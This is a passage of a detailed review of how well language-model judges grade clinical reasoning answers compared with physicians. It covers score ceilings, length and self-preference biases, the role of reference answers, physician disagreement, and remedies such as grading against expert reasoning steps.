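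Li and colleagues describe a related problem in studies where models assign diagnosis codes to patient records. The codes were plausible diagnoses, but the judges made mistakes about when each condition applied to the patient. They confused long-standing conditions with newly inferred ones and mishandled conditions from the patient's past, which made the coding models look better than they were.

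In the rheumatology study *Development and Nationwide Multicentre Evaluation of Guideline-Grounded Large Language Model Chatbots*, however, a judge agreed substantially with physicians on whether chatbot answers were complete, correct and centered on the patient, but only weakly on whether they followed guidelines. The judge was also stricter than either of two rheumatologists about whether an answer was ready for patients to use. Agreement alone does not show that the judge could rank the answers, particularly if most were good, but these results do not support the idea that judges always miss gaps or are always lenient.

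Judges can also notice a poor fit that people miss. The review *Artificial Authority* describes a GPT-4o judge that graded 94 sets of medical questions and answers. An audit of its explanations showed that it had objected to drugs that do not treat asthma, which human reviewers had let through. Each set included a correct answer for comparison, and the text named the unsuitable drugs, so the judge had something specific to object to. The enoxaparin dose is also in the text, but a judge has to connect it with an eGFR that the answer never mentions in order to object to it.

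## Why do judges miss these differences?

No single cause explains all the failures, and researchers have tested some proposed causes much better than others. Judges score more generously when they have no correct answer to compare with, some reward longer answers, and a single printed score can hide a small difference between two answers. The evidence is mixed on whether vague criteria and scoring answers one at a time contribute to the problem. Training models to be agreeable may also make them lenient judges, but this is still a conjecture. Some judges also favor their own answers, which is a separate problem because it puts answers in the wrong order rather than making their scores alike.

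### Fluency, length and first impressions

Good answers tend to be fluent, organized and detailed, so a judge may assess quality by these features alone. A longer or more polished answer would then score higher even if its reasoning was no better. In a 2023 study of judges for general chatbots, Lianmin Zheng and colleagues described a preference for long answers, or verbosity bias. Later tests also tend to measure length, which is easier to quantify than fluency.

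In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models answer 620 questions that US physicians had asked during their work. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question. Doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places better, controlling for which model wrote it. In simulated consultations, the difference was between 1.66 and 3.00 places. But longer answers may also contain more useful detail, and physicians have not finished the review that could settle this.

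An experiment in *The Unreliable Judges* by Alvarez-Arenas, Jimenez-Carretero and colleagues (2026) is harder to explain that way. According to Ansari and colleagues, long answers still got high scores when the researchers paired them with unrelated questions, which left the answers' form intact but made them irrelevant.

Answer length affects some judges' scores more than others'. In *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), Williams, Rutunda and colleagues had five models and six clinicians score answers to questions from community health workers in Rwanda. Some answers came from LLMs and others from clinicians. The table gives odds ratios, where 1 means no preference and 2 means the odds of a higher score double. The length column shows the effect of one standard unit of extra length.

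| Grader | Preference for longer answers | Preference for answers from its own family |
|---|---|---|
| Human clinicians | 1.20 | 2.65 |
| MedGemma | 1.11 | 0.79 |
| GPT-5 | 1.20 | 1.23 |
| GPT-OSS | 1.98 | 1.05 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 2.57 | not reported |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.38 | 1.66 |

The clinicians also slightly favored longer answers, so a small preference for length may be reasonable. GPT-5 and MedGemma favored length no more than the clinicians did, but the other three judges relied on it far more. Claude was one of those three, even though its average severity was closest to the clinicians'. A judge can therefore match experts on average and still respond to different features of the answers.

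Other studies found little or no effect of answer length. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports a verbosity bias below 0.011 for all its judges in pairwise comparisons under a single rubric. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found no length bias in judges that graded exam answers with a detailed rubric. According to *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), stronger judges have less verbosity bias but still have some.

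A simple preference for length does not explain the results of the German audit by Pakull and colleagues either. A judge that favored length should overrate both the conciseness and the thoroughness of clinical report summaries. The audit's best-aligned judge, GPT-OSS-120B, overrated conciseness by 1.31 points on a five-point scale but underrated thoroughness by 0.48 points.

A good impression on one criterion can also raise the scores on others. Psychologists call this the halo effect and have documented it in human raters since 1920. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites 2024 work by Stureborg and colleagues as evidence of related effects in language models. *LLM Judges as Raters* measured the halo effect in 12 essay-scoring judges as the correlation left between sub-scores after a statistical model accounted for essay quality and judge severity. Asking for each sub-score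 in a separate call halved the effect. However, no judge showed a stronger effect than the more affected of two trained human raters.

A halo effect between criteria cannot be the main reason for the near-perfect coherence scores in AI Consilium, because Bokov and colleagues used a separate call for each criterion. The evidence that fluency affects judges is weaker than the evidence for length. In *CLExEval*, for example, the researchers inferred the influence of a confident style from answers that the judges had wrongly passed, and did not test it by rewriting the same reasoning in better and worse prose.

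### A judge that does not know the answer

A judge that could not solve a case would have trouble recognizing a plausible mistake in someone else's solution. For example, a judge has to know what else raises D-dimer to see that a raised level does not confirm an embolism. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) similarly argues that a model's ability on a task may limit its validity as a judge of that task. If so, giving the judge the correct answer should change its scores, mostly for answers that are wrong in plausible ways.

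*Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* (Cardenal-Antolin, Fellay and colleagues, 2026) tested the first of these predictions. Ten models answered 63 open-ended questions about HIV five times each. Using an expert-validated answer as a reference, GPT-4o scored each response from 0 to 5 on comprehension, reasoning, knowledge, demographic bias and potential harm. When the researchers removed the reference and changed nothing else in the prompt, every model's scores rose, by 0.73 points on average.

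The size of the rise also fits the explanation. The smallest rise, 0.38 points, was for Llama 3.2-1B, a very small model included as an example of poor answers, even though its low scores had the most room to improve. The largest, 0.95, was for Med42 v2-70B, which ranked sixth of the ten for reasoning. The judge could apparently recognize many plainly bad answers without the reference but was more generous to middling ones. The higher scores are not necessarily wrong, because a reference can also make a judge reject valid alternatives. Clinicians checked only the scores GPT-4o gave with the reference.

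*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* found a similar effect on exams. With a rubric that included the official answer, small judges gave the same scores as the most expensive ones, and the choice of judge accounted for only 0.2% of the variation in scores. Without the rubric, a judge in effect had to answer the exam question before it could grade the answer. Scores rose, the judges disagreed more, and the amount of reasoning they did began to matter.

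Lack of knowledge cannot explain every failure, though. In the studies by Fox and colleagues and by Dinc and Ardic, judges missed errors even though the prompt contained the facts needed to find them. Ghafouri's judges sometimes noticed an error without objecting to it. Judges can recognize many false claims without a reference. In a test described in *Artificial Authority*, five open models flagged nearly all of 35 answers that sounded plausible but contradicted medical consensus.

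A related proposal is that judges miss the same errors as the models they grade. In a possible example from Williams and colleagues, the judges gave practically every answer a perfect score for avoiding demographic bias, while the local clinicians found bias in some. Language models are known to produce biased text, so the judges may not recognize bias that they would write themselves. Another possible explanation is that the judges applied a different definition of "bias" than the clinicians in Rwanda did. Telling these explanations apart would require testing whether a judge misses the errors it makes as an author more often than other errors of the same difficulty.

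### One printed score

At the point in its reply where the score belongs, a language model gives every possible next token a probability. The program then usually keeps only the most probable score. Suppose a judge gives the strong answer in the knee-replacement case a probability of 0.65 for a 5 and 0.35 for a 4, and gives the mediocre answer 0.55 and 0.45. It prints "5" for both. The expected scores, which weight each possible score by its probability, are different:

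strong answer: 0.65 × 5 + 0.35 × 4 = 4.65

mediocre answer: 0.55 × 5 + 0.45 × 4 = 4.55

Printing only the most likely score can also exaggerate a difference. If a judge gives one answer a 0.51 probability of a 5 and another a 0.49 probability, with the rest on a 4, it prints a 5 for the first and a 4 for the second, although their expected scores differ by only 0.02.

Many programs sample the score from the model's probabilities instead of taking the most probable score. In the example, the two answers would then tie in 51.5% of single comparisons, the strong answer would win 29.25%, and the mediocre one would win 19.25%. Averaging repeated calls would eventually reveal the gap of 0.10, but it would take about 190 calls per answer to reduce the standard error of the gap to 0.05.

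*TrustJudge* (2025) shows more generally that two answers can have the same most probable score but different expected scores. G-Eval, a 2023 method for judging summaries and dialogue, had already weighted each score by its probability, and *Artificial Authority* reports that this better captured subtle differences between texts.

Experiments show that this loss matters in practice. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), taking the most probable score produced more ties than any other method and the lowest accuracy among methods that return whole-number scores. Averaging the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, did better. Liu, James and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *JudgeMoE* that scores based on the full distribution usually outperformed a single printed score.

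The effect is probably smaller for judges that write out their reasons first. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference* found that such reasoning often concentrates the probability on one score, so the average is close to the printed number and adds little information. The expected score also depends on the judge's probabilities, so it can't separate two answers when the judge is equally certain that both deserve a 5.

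The HIV study is a clinical example of coarse output. Cardenal-Antolin and colleagues defined the score levels as ranges, such as 1 to 2 and 2 to 3, so that GPT-4o could give intermediate scores, but it still gave mostly whole numbers. The researchers expect this to add noise without favoring any model, since GPT-4o judged every model with the same rubric. That is reasonable for averages over 315 answers per model, but a whole-number score can easily hide the difference between two individual answers. The study does not report the underlying probabilities, so it is unclear whether GPT-4o's scores hid such differences.

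Rounding also cannot account for the judge's largest disagreement with clinicians, which was about safety. Four clinicians scored nine of the answers, and GPT-4o's safety scores for these answers were on average 1.22 points higher than theirs. Rounding to the nearest whole number changes a score by at most half a point. Although GPT-4o was most lenient on safety, it also ordered the answers best on that criterion, with a rank correlation of 0.82 with the clinicians' scores, compared with 0.60 for reasoning. These figures are rough because they come from only nine answers.

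### Criteria that each judge fills in differently

A criterion such as "adequate depth" does not define how many alternative diagnoses an answer should weigh, or how thoroughly, so each judge has to supply its own standard. One would then expect judges to disagree with each other, scores to shift when the wording changes, and more precise criteria to improve agreement with experts.

There is some evidence for all three. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* cites research by Feuer and colleagues in which judges gave some quality criteria more weight than others and scored them inconsistently. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, rewording the rubric changed which judges were most severe, at least in English, where the rank correlation between their severity before and after was 0.56, compared with 0.89 in Portuguese. *Artificial Authority* describes a study of online psychotherapy in which models rated the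 relationship between counselor and client. Detailed guidelines raised the average correlation with human ratings by about 24%. For the hard-to-define question of whether the counselor and client liked each other, GPT-4's correlation rose by 76%.

In contrast, Pakull and colleagues found that adding detailed rules for each criterion increased the average error of all the models when they scored German clinical texts one at a time. They suggest that the rules replaced a model's learned sense of words like "thorough" with a definition it then applied badly. This explanation is untested, but the result shows that a more detailed criterion is not always clearer to the judge. Adding graded examples reduced the error for three of the six judges.

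Broad criteria may add very little to a judge's own standard. When Ansari and colleagues removed their five criteria and asked only for a ranking by overall quality, the judges ordered 91.5% of pairs the same way as before. The criteria were one-line questions, such as how completely the answer addressed the question, so more specific criteria might still have an effect. On exams, *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* found that nearly all of a rubric's benefit came from the official answer, which suggests that the judges had mainly lacked the answer rather than a definition of quality.

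### Scoring without a comparison

A judge that scores one answer at a time has no better answer to compare it with. The mediocre answer about the knee-replacement patient may look complete to a reader who hasn't seen the strong one. If this is one reason the scores are similar, judges should distinguish answers better when they score them side by side.

Some results support this. In the best-of-several study described earlier, direct comparison produced far fewer ties than separate scoring. But a forced choice reduces ties by design, whether or not the choice is right. The same caution applies to the results of Ansari and colleagues, whose judges saw all eight answers before scoring and ranking them. The weakest model came near the bottom of most rankings but still received 66% of the rubric points, so seeing better answers did not stop the judges from scoring weak ones generously.

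Pakull and colleagues found pairwise comparison to be the least reliable format. Judges' chance-corrected agreement with experts ranged from 0.20 to 0.50 when they compared two discharge summaries, and from 0.62 to 0.87 when they scored other texts individually. Judges also reversed between 17% and 34% of their pairwise verdicts when the order of the summaries was swapped. But the formats used different texts, and experts also agreed less on the discharge summaries, so the study does not show that comparison itself made the judges worse. Scoring texts individually is still a plausible cause of tied scores, but there is no clear evidence that it causes judges to miss flaws in clinical reasoning.

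### Training for agreeable answers

Developers train chatbots partly on people's preferences among replies, and people may prefer a supportive reply to a critical one. A model trained this way might also tend toward approval when it grades, which would make it lenient in general and push its scores toward the maximum.

Researchers have observed such leniency. *Enabling Multi-Agent Systems as Learning Designers* (2025), a study of teaching materials, found that a judge gave all the systems near-maximum scores on several criteria, and it mentions "positivity bias" as a known limitation of LLM judges. But this term doesn't identify the cause of the high scores, since a judge could also give them because it had overlooked the flaws.

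The differences between judges are evidence against preference training making judges lenient in general. In the Rwandan study, the odds that Gemini 2.5 Pro would give an answer a higher score than clinicians did were 5.81, while for GPT-5 they were only 0.33. Both are chatbots trained to be helpful, but their training differs in many ways, so some methods could still cause leniency and others prevent it. A direct test would have the same model grade the same answers before and after preference training, with physicians' scores for comparison. Williams and colleagues, Buckley and colleagues, and Cardenal-Antolin and colleagues compared finished models with physicians, so they could not isolate the effect of preference training, and the explanation remains a conjecture for clinical judges.

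### Self-preference and machine-written text

A judge shows self-preference if it favors an answer because the judge itself or a related model wrote it. This bias can make a mediocre answer score higher than an excellent one, even if the judge uses the whole scale. A broader preference for machine-written text looks similar when the competing answers come from people.

*Research through Evaluation for Large Language Model in Patient-Clinician Communications* (Hao, Holmes and colleagues, 2026) compared two replies to each of 157 messages from patients with prostate cancer, one written by the clinical team at the Mayo Clinic and the other by a bot based on GPT-4. Clinicians who did not know the source rated the team's replies higher for completeness, correctness and clarity, and the bot's replies higher only for empathy.

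Judges from all three model families scored the bot's replies higher than the team's. Out of 20 points, GPT-4o's average scores were 17.70 for the bot and 15.83 for the team, Gemini 1.5 Pro's were 15.05 and 13.14, and Llama 3.1's were 15.5 and 13.57. Length probably doesn't explain the difference, since the bot's replies were only slightly longer (135 words against 132).

The study attributes the pattern partly to self-recognition, but its results for GPT-4, the model behind the bot, are inconsistent. The text describes GPT-4 as favoring the bot, while GPT-4's published average scores are 17.7 for the bot and 19.45 for the clinical team. Gemini and Llama wrote none of the replies, so their preferences are better evidence of a general bias toward machine-written replies.

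Pakull and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with discharge summaries. Experts preferred the human-written summary in 84.6% of comparisons, while GPT-OSS-120B did so in only 66.3%. A Qwen model wrote the machine summaries, but some judges from other families favored them more strongly than Qwen did, so judges recognizing their own text cannot be the main cause. The researchers instead suspect surface features common in model-written text. G-Eval showed the same tendency in 2023, scoring GPT-3.5's summaries above human ones even where human annotators preferred the human ones.

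Judges are not always wrong to prefer machine-written answers. In *Assessment of Physician Preferences for Large Language Model–Generated Responses*, physicians ranked the models' answers above those of other physicians. The patient-message and discharge-summary results are troubling because experts read the same texts and disagreed with the judges.

To separate self-preference from the quality of an answer, Ansari and colleagues kept the answer fixed and changed the judge:

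rank bias = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the answer's own model

If the other models rank an answer fifth on average and the model that wrote it ranks it second, the bias is +3. All eight models had a positive bias, averaging 1.22 places. The table gives the bias for five of them, along with two simpler measures.

| Judge | Rank bias | Score bias (0–5 scale) | Own answer beats a competitor |
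|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +2.94 | +0.32 | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | +2.22 | −0.75 | 93.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | +0.97 | +0.02 | 99.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | +0.73 | +0.64 | 30.2% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | +0.32 | 0.00 | 18.8% |

Opus's 99.4% mostly reflects the quality of its answers, since the other judges also ranked them first overall. Terra gave its own answers lower scores than the other judges did but still ranked them well above where the others placed them, which is possible because Terra scores harshly in general.

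Labeling each answer with its author's name slightly weakened the bias, from 1.24 to 1.15 places on the same questions, so judges do not need to know which answer is theirs to favor it. A model may simply write and grade by the same idea of a good answer. A judge may also sometimes have been right about its own answer when the other seven judges were wrong, but there were no physicians' rankings to check this against.

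Self-preference was less uniform in studies where judges graded separate yes-or-no criteria. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), Pombal, Rei and Martins measured how often 12 judges wrongly marked a HealthBench criterion as met, then divided each judge's error rate on its own answers by its rate on answers from unrelated models. GPT-5 showed clear self-preference with a ratio of 1.54, and five other judges had smaller ratios above 1. Four judges were stricter with their own answers, including Llama 4 Maverick at 0.71, and two showed no clear difference. The study determined correctness by a majority vote of five models rather than by physicians' verdicts, which Pombal and colleagues note probably makes self-preference look smaller than it is.

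Other studies also found judges without self-preference. In the Rwandan study, GPT-OSS showed no clear preference for its own family, and MedGemma scored its family's answers lower. The clinicians preferred answers by other clinicians more strongly than any judge preferred its own family's answers, although the clinicians' answers may have suited local practice better. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* found no family bias on exams when the judges had the rubric. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that flaws in experimental design distort many measurements of self-preference, so some studies that found it may have overestimated it.

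Self-preference is therefore well established for some judges, including GPT-5, but not all judges show it on all tasks. It matters most when the models are close in quality. In the rankings by Ansari and colleagues, the models in second to sixth place were only 1.25 places apart on average, about the same as the average rank bias. If one of those five models had been the only judge, its preference for its own answers could have changed their order.

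## Is the ceiling in the judge, the rubric or the physicians?

The ceiling can be in the judge, the rubric or the physicians. A judge that gives nearly every answer full marks may have overlooked real differences. But the answers may also be equally good, the rubric may have no points left for a better answer, or the physicians who set the standard may be just as generous. The judge's scores look the same in all four cases, so distinguishing the cases requires physicians' opinions of the same answers.

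### Four explanations

Physicians can give two kinds of evidence. They can score the answers with the judge's rubric, or rank them by quality without a rubric.

| Explanation for the judge's uniform high scores | Physicians' scores with the same rubric | Physicians' ranking without a rubric |
|---|---|---|
| The answers are equally good | Near the top | No consistent order |
| The rubric cannot express the difference | Near the top | Consistent order |
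| The physicians score leniently | Near the top, but a stricter panel's scores would spread out | Consistent order |
| The judge misses the difference | Spread out | Consistent order |

High scores from physicians therefore do not show that the answers are equally good. In the knee-replacement case, a physician using the Bond score would have to give both answers a 5, even if they thought one was clearly better. The explanations can also apply together, since a lenient judge may be using a coarse rubric on strong answers. Neither kind of evidence exists for the near-perfect coherence scores that Bokov and colleagues report.

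### When physicians give top marks too

Human graders alone can produce a ceiling. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026) compared five language models with Kenyan doctors on 507 clinical scenarios written by nurses. Six family physicians scored the answers from 1 to 5 in 11 domains without being told who wrote them. The study's statistical model gave every language model a probability above 0.9 of scoring 4 or 5 in each domain.

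For logical coherence, the physicians gave the doctors an average of 2.96 and the five models 4.30 to 4.73. For including all critical information, the averages were 2.58 and 4.16 to 4.68. The scale could therefore register weak answers, but the models' results overlapped in most domains.

Two differences make the gap between doctors and models harder to interpret. The doctors' answers had a median of 100 words, while the models' medians ranged from 377 to 1,015, so the physicians rating the answers may have guessed which ones came from models. The doctors were also advising a nurse, while the prompt told the models to act as a professor of primary healthcare. Neither difference explains why all five models scored so well in every domain, although length may have helped them all.

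The physicians also agreed poorly on individual answers. Their weighted kappa for the models' answers ranged from −0.10 to 0.40, depending on the model and domain. Kappa tends to be lower when scores are as close to the maximum as the models' were, but it was not much higher for the doctors' answers (0.07 to 0.55), many of which scored in the middle of the scale. The physicians evidently thought the models' answers were good, but they showed little sign of agreeing on which were better.

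A rubric can also separate weaker groups but have too low a maximum score to separate stronger ones. In *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), physicians used the R-IDEA rubric to score 80 answers by o1-preview, an OpenAI model, and gave 78 of them a perfect 10. On the same cases in an earlier study, GPT-4 had 47 perfect scores, senior physicians 28 and physicians in training 16. R-IDEA had distinguished these groups, but a model that reasoned better than o1-preview could hardly have scored higher. R-IDEA stops counting objective findings at two, so a third finding or a more careful weighing of the first two adds nothing to the score.

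Skewed physician scores make it hard to test a judge. Brodeur and colleagues also had two physicians score o1-preview's testing plans from 0 to 2 by comparing them with the tests the patients' doctors had used. Of the plans, 87.5% got a 2, 11% got a 1 and 1.5% got a 0. The two physicians gave the same score to 113 of 132 plans (86%), but their kappa was only 0.28. Buckley and colleagues included these scores in GRAND-ROUNDS but left the task out of their judge experiments because of the skew. A judge that gave every plan a 2 would have been right 87.5% of the time, slightly more often than the two physicians agreed.

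Scores for demographic bias show why physicians and judges need to grade the same answers. In Kenya, physicians gave the models' answers averages of 4.91 to 4.94 for avoiding bias, and the doctors' answers 4.86. An LLM judge that gave similar scores there would have matched the physicians. In Rwanda, where Williams and colleagues compared physicians and judges on the same answers, the judges' bias scores were almost all perfect but the physicians' were not, so that ceiling came from the judges.

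### High scores from a few words of a case

Buckley and colleagues tested how much of a case a model needs to score well. They first gave GPT-5 only the opening words, then lengthened the text by 10 tokens at a time up to 190 and by 100 at a time after that. At each step, GPT-5 answered and PrecepTron, the judge they had trained on physicians' scores, graded the answer with the task's usual rubric.

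Fifty tokens are about 40 words, while a typical NEJM conference case has about 1,600 tokens. The table shows how often GPT-5 succeeded with 50 tokens or fewer.

| Task | Measure of success | Success within 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 50 NEJM conference cases | Correct diagnosis among ten listed | 42% |
| 50 NEJM conference cases | Correct diagnosis among three listed | 14% |
| 50 NEJM conference cases | Correct single diagnosis | 12% |
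| 4 "landmark" diagnostic cases | At least 80% of the 19-point rubric | 4 of 4 |
| 5 Grey Matters management questions | At least 80% of the question's rubric | 4 of 5 |

On three of the management questions, GPT-5 reached 80% within the first 10 tokens. Gemma-4-31B, a smaller open model, showed the same pattern but needed somewhat more text. Memorization probably doesn't explain this, because the NEJM cases appeared after both models' training data ended and the other cases had never been public.

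If an answer based on 40 words can earn 80% of the points, only 20% are left for how the model handles the rest of the case, which is less than 4 points on the 19-point rubric. An answer that weighs the later findings carefully could then outscore one that ignores them by at most that much, whoever applied the rubric. Buckley and colleagues suggest that such rubrics reward good guesses but don't test whether a model takes in new information, revises its first impression and avoids settling on a diagnosis too early.

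Some of the guesses were very good. Given only the words "A 19-year-old woman was admitted to this", GPT-5 ranked anti-NMDA receptor encephalitis first. This immune attack on the brain, often linked to an ovarian tumor, was part of the final diagnosis. The text mentioned no symptoms, so GPT-5 could only have relied on the patient's age and sex and on the kind of case that journals publish.

The management questions often contained strong hints. One asked whether to draw fluid from the abdomen and chest of a patient described to GPT-5 only as a 50-year-old woman with alcoholic cirrhosis. GPT-5 gave the standard rule for any hospital patient with cirrhosis and fluid in the abdomen. This general advice is sound, but a rubric that gives it nearly full marks cannot test whether the model would have detected something unusual about this patient.

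### Was the trained judge too generous?

The high scores could also come from PrecepTron. On complete landmark cases, it agreed with physicians on 61% of answers, slightly less often than they agreed with each other. But it was trained on answers to complete cases, and Buckley and colleagues report no physician scores for the answers based on fragments.

One of the published examples is hard to explain by the rubric alone. Given only that a 63-year-old woman had worsening fatigue and didn't "feel normal", GPT-5 listed an underactive thyroid, iron-deficiency anemia and depression. The correct diagnosis was pernicious anemia, which comes from a lack of vitamin B12, yet the answer got at least 80% of the points.

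A score of 80% on the 19-point rubric requires at least 16 whole points. If GPT-5 earned nothing for its wrong final diagnosis, it lost 2 points there and could have lost only one more, so it must have earned at least 11 of the 12 points for findings that support or oppose each diagnosis. Yet the text contained hardly any findings. GPT-5 may have listed features typical of each disease, and the judge may have credited them without checking whether the patient had them. A physician following the rubric strictly would probably have given a much lower score.

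PrecepTron also gave GPT-5 a doubtful Bond score of 5 in the case of a 70-year-old woman whose heart was racing because of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. The final diagnosis was a fistula (an abnormal passage) between the esophagus and the sac around the heart, which developed after treatment for the atrial fibrillation. GPT-5 listed three rhythm disorders and no fistula. Buckley and colleagues call the score borderline and suggest that PrecepTron may have learned leniency from the physicians whose scores it was trained on.

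They argue that a lenient judge cannot be the whole explanation, since the other three NEJM examples they show contain the diagnosis. This argument is convincing for the NEJM cases, where anyone can compare the list with the answer. For the landmark cases, the experiment cannot distinguish a lenient rubric from a lenient judge. Having physicians grade the same short-text answers would distinguish the two.

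### How disagreement among physicians limits a judge

Physicians often disagree about whether an answer meets a criterion, and when they do, no judge can agree with all of them. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analyzed 29,511 cases in which two or more physicians had decided whether an answer met a criterion, and found that the physicians disagreed in 22.5% of them.

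About 94% of the cases had exactly two physicians. If all of them did, a judge that matched every unanimous verdict would still agree with only one physician in each split case. Its average agreement with individual physicians would be:

77.5% + 22.5% / 2 = 88.75%

No judge could exceed this limit, but it is higher than 77.5%, the rate at which the physicians agreed with each other. Buckley and colleagues describe agreement between physicians as an upper bound for judges, but a judge can exceed that rate and still be within the limit, as some of theirs did.

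Comparing a judge with a consensus raises the limit further, because the individual physicians' errors partly cancel out. Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, had ten physicians mark short answers as correct or incorrect. The average kappa was 0.612 between two physicians and 0.709 between one physician and the consensus of the others. The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, reached 0.694 against the physicians' consensus. The fair comparison is with 0.709, which it nearly matched, since comparing it with 0.612 would make it look better than a physician.

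Some disagreement between physicians is avoidable. In the HealthBench data, physicians split on 28.0% of cases in which the question was ambiguous or left out information, compared with 13.2% of cases without uncertainty and 13.4% of cases in which the only uncertainty was medical. Filling in missing details could therefore help, though ambiguity and missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

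Some HealthBench physicians were consistently stricter than others, but this accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in their verdicts. Such differences can matter much more in a small panel. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, one clinician accepted 52% of 50 answers and another accepted 70%. A judge that accepted 70% would look 18 percentage points too lenient compared with the first clinician, but calibrated compared with the second.

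### Errors where physicians agree

Disagreement among physicians does not explain a judge's errors on cases where the physicians agree, and average agreement can hide those errors. At the HealthBench rate of disagreement, two physicians would agree on 775 of 1,000 cases. A judge could contradict them on 112 of those 775 and still agree with each physician 77.5% of the time on average, as often as the physicians agree with each other.

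But a third physician could also contradict verdicts that the first two share. If the third agreed with each of them 77.5% of the time, as often as they agree with each other, the third would contradict about 112 of those verdicts. Agreement between two physicians is therefore only moderate evidence that a judge that disagrees with them is wrong.

The evidence is much stronger when a larger panel agrees, because ordinary differences of opinion among physicians are unlikely to explain why the judge disagrees. When texts were scored individually, the judges tested by Pakull and colleagues diverged most from the experts, by one measure, where the experts were unanimous. Such errors come from the judge or from information missing from its prompt.

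Even when clinicians agree little with each other, judges can agree with them less. In the Rwandan study, the average kappa was 0.32 between two clinicians and 0.22 between a judge and a clinician. The judges agreed with each other more than the clinicians did, with an average kappa of 0.53, so they seem to have shared a standard that differed from the clinicians'.

### Diagnosing a particular ceiling

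To find the source of a ceiling, researchers can have physicians blindly rank a sample of the judge's top-scored answers. For example, they could take 40 cases and choose two top-scored answers to each, similar in length and format. Three physicians would then independently pick the answer with the better reasoning from each pair, without seeing the rubric, the judge's scores or the models' names.

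If the physicians chose at random, all three would pick the same answer in a quarter of the pairs, or about 10 of the 40. The chance of all three agreeing on 20 or more pairs would be less than one in a thousand. Agreement that high would mean that the answers differ in a way physicians recognize but the judge or the rubric does not capture. The physicians should also give their reasons, because their agreement could come from a shared preference for a certain style.

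The next step is to have physicians score the same pairs with the rubric. If their scores put the answers in the same order as the ranking, the rubric can capture the difference and the judge missed it. If their scores also tie, either the rubric is too coarse or the physicians are applying it too generously. Reading the criteria usually shows which, because it reveals whether better reasoning could have earned more points.

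Physicians may also fail to rank the answers consistently. In *Large Language Models as Examinees and Graders in Simulated General Surgery* (Huang, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026), three surgeons scored six models' answers to three exam-style cases. Their Cronbach's alpha, a measure of consistency that is normally between 0 and 1, was −0.923, which means their scores tended to move in opposite directions. The study was very small, and the surgeons had not practiced applying the rubric together. Six LLM graders were more consistent, with an alpha of 0.697, but this does not show that their scores were correct.

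An inconsistent ranking could mean that the answers are equally good or that the physicians cannot tell them apart. Adding some deliberately weakened answers helps to separate these possibilities. For example, researchers could copy the strong answer about the knee-replacement patient and remove its reasons for doubting pneumonia and a heart attack. If the physicians reliably rank such copies lower but cannot agree on an order for the original answers, those answers are probably close in quality and the judge's uniform scores may be fair. If the physicians do not reliably rank the weakened copies lower either, their ranking cannot show whether the judge's scores are fair.

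## What makes a judge discriminate better?

A remedy can bring a judge's scores closer to physicians' scores without making the judge better at ranking answers. Rescaling the scores afterward, for example, corrects only their average. Of the remedies researchers have tested on clinical reasoning, giving the judge an expert's reasoning has most clearly improved ranking. Training on physicians' scores probably helps too, if the training examples include weak answers. Case-specific checklists help when an item names the fact that is wrong or missing.

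### Checking an expert's steps one by one

*Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models* (Zhou, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tests whether expert reasoning improves automated grading. Its benchmark, MedThink-Bench, consists of 500 difficult questions from ten public collections. Two physicians independently wrote the reasoning steps for each question, and a third settled disagreements. Twelve models then answered the questions and explained their reasoning.

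The judge, GPT-4o-mini, compared each expert step with the model's whole explanation and decided whether the explanation supported it:

score = expert steps that the explanation supports / all expert steps

The explanation can therefore differ from the expert's in order, length and wording. In an example from the preprint by Zhou and colleagues, a man developed a fever and a cough after a week in the hospital for a stroke, and the task was to identify the most likely microbe. The expert reasoning had three steps: the findings suggest a bacterial infection, the timing suggests hospital-acquired pneumonia, and the most common cause in such a patient is *Staphylococcus aureus*. Llama-3.3-70B's explanation included the first two steps but named a different bacterium, so it scored 2/3.

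For comparison, the same judge also graded every explanation without the expert steps. It estimated how many steps the question required, then counted how many the explanation covered.

| | Experts | Judge with expert steps | Judge without expert steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest average score of a model | 0.453 | 0.482 | 0.823 |
| Highest average score of a model | 0.759 | 0.769 | 0.907 |
| Correlation with experts' scores | – | 0.68 to 0.87 | 0.01 to 0.27 |
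| Agreement with experts' ranking of models (Kendall's tau) | – | 0.88 | 0.06 |

Without the steps, the judge scored leniently and within a narrow range. Its averages for the twelve models were within 0.09 of each other, while the experts' averages covered a range of 0.31. It also ranked the models in nearly random order. Kendall's tau is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Twelve models form 66 pairs, so if there were no ties, the judge agreed with the experts on the order of 62 pairs with the steps and 35 without them, compared with about 33 for guessing.

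Zhou and colleagues also divided the explanations into low, medium and high quality according to the experts' scores. With the expert steps, the scores from several judge models differed significantly among the three groups (p < 0.001). Without the steps, some of the tests found no clear difference. These tests only detect whether scores differ somewhere among the groups, so a judge could pass just by recognizing the poor explanations. A separate test would be needed to show that a judge can tell medium from high quality.

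### How far the MedThink-Bench result carries

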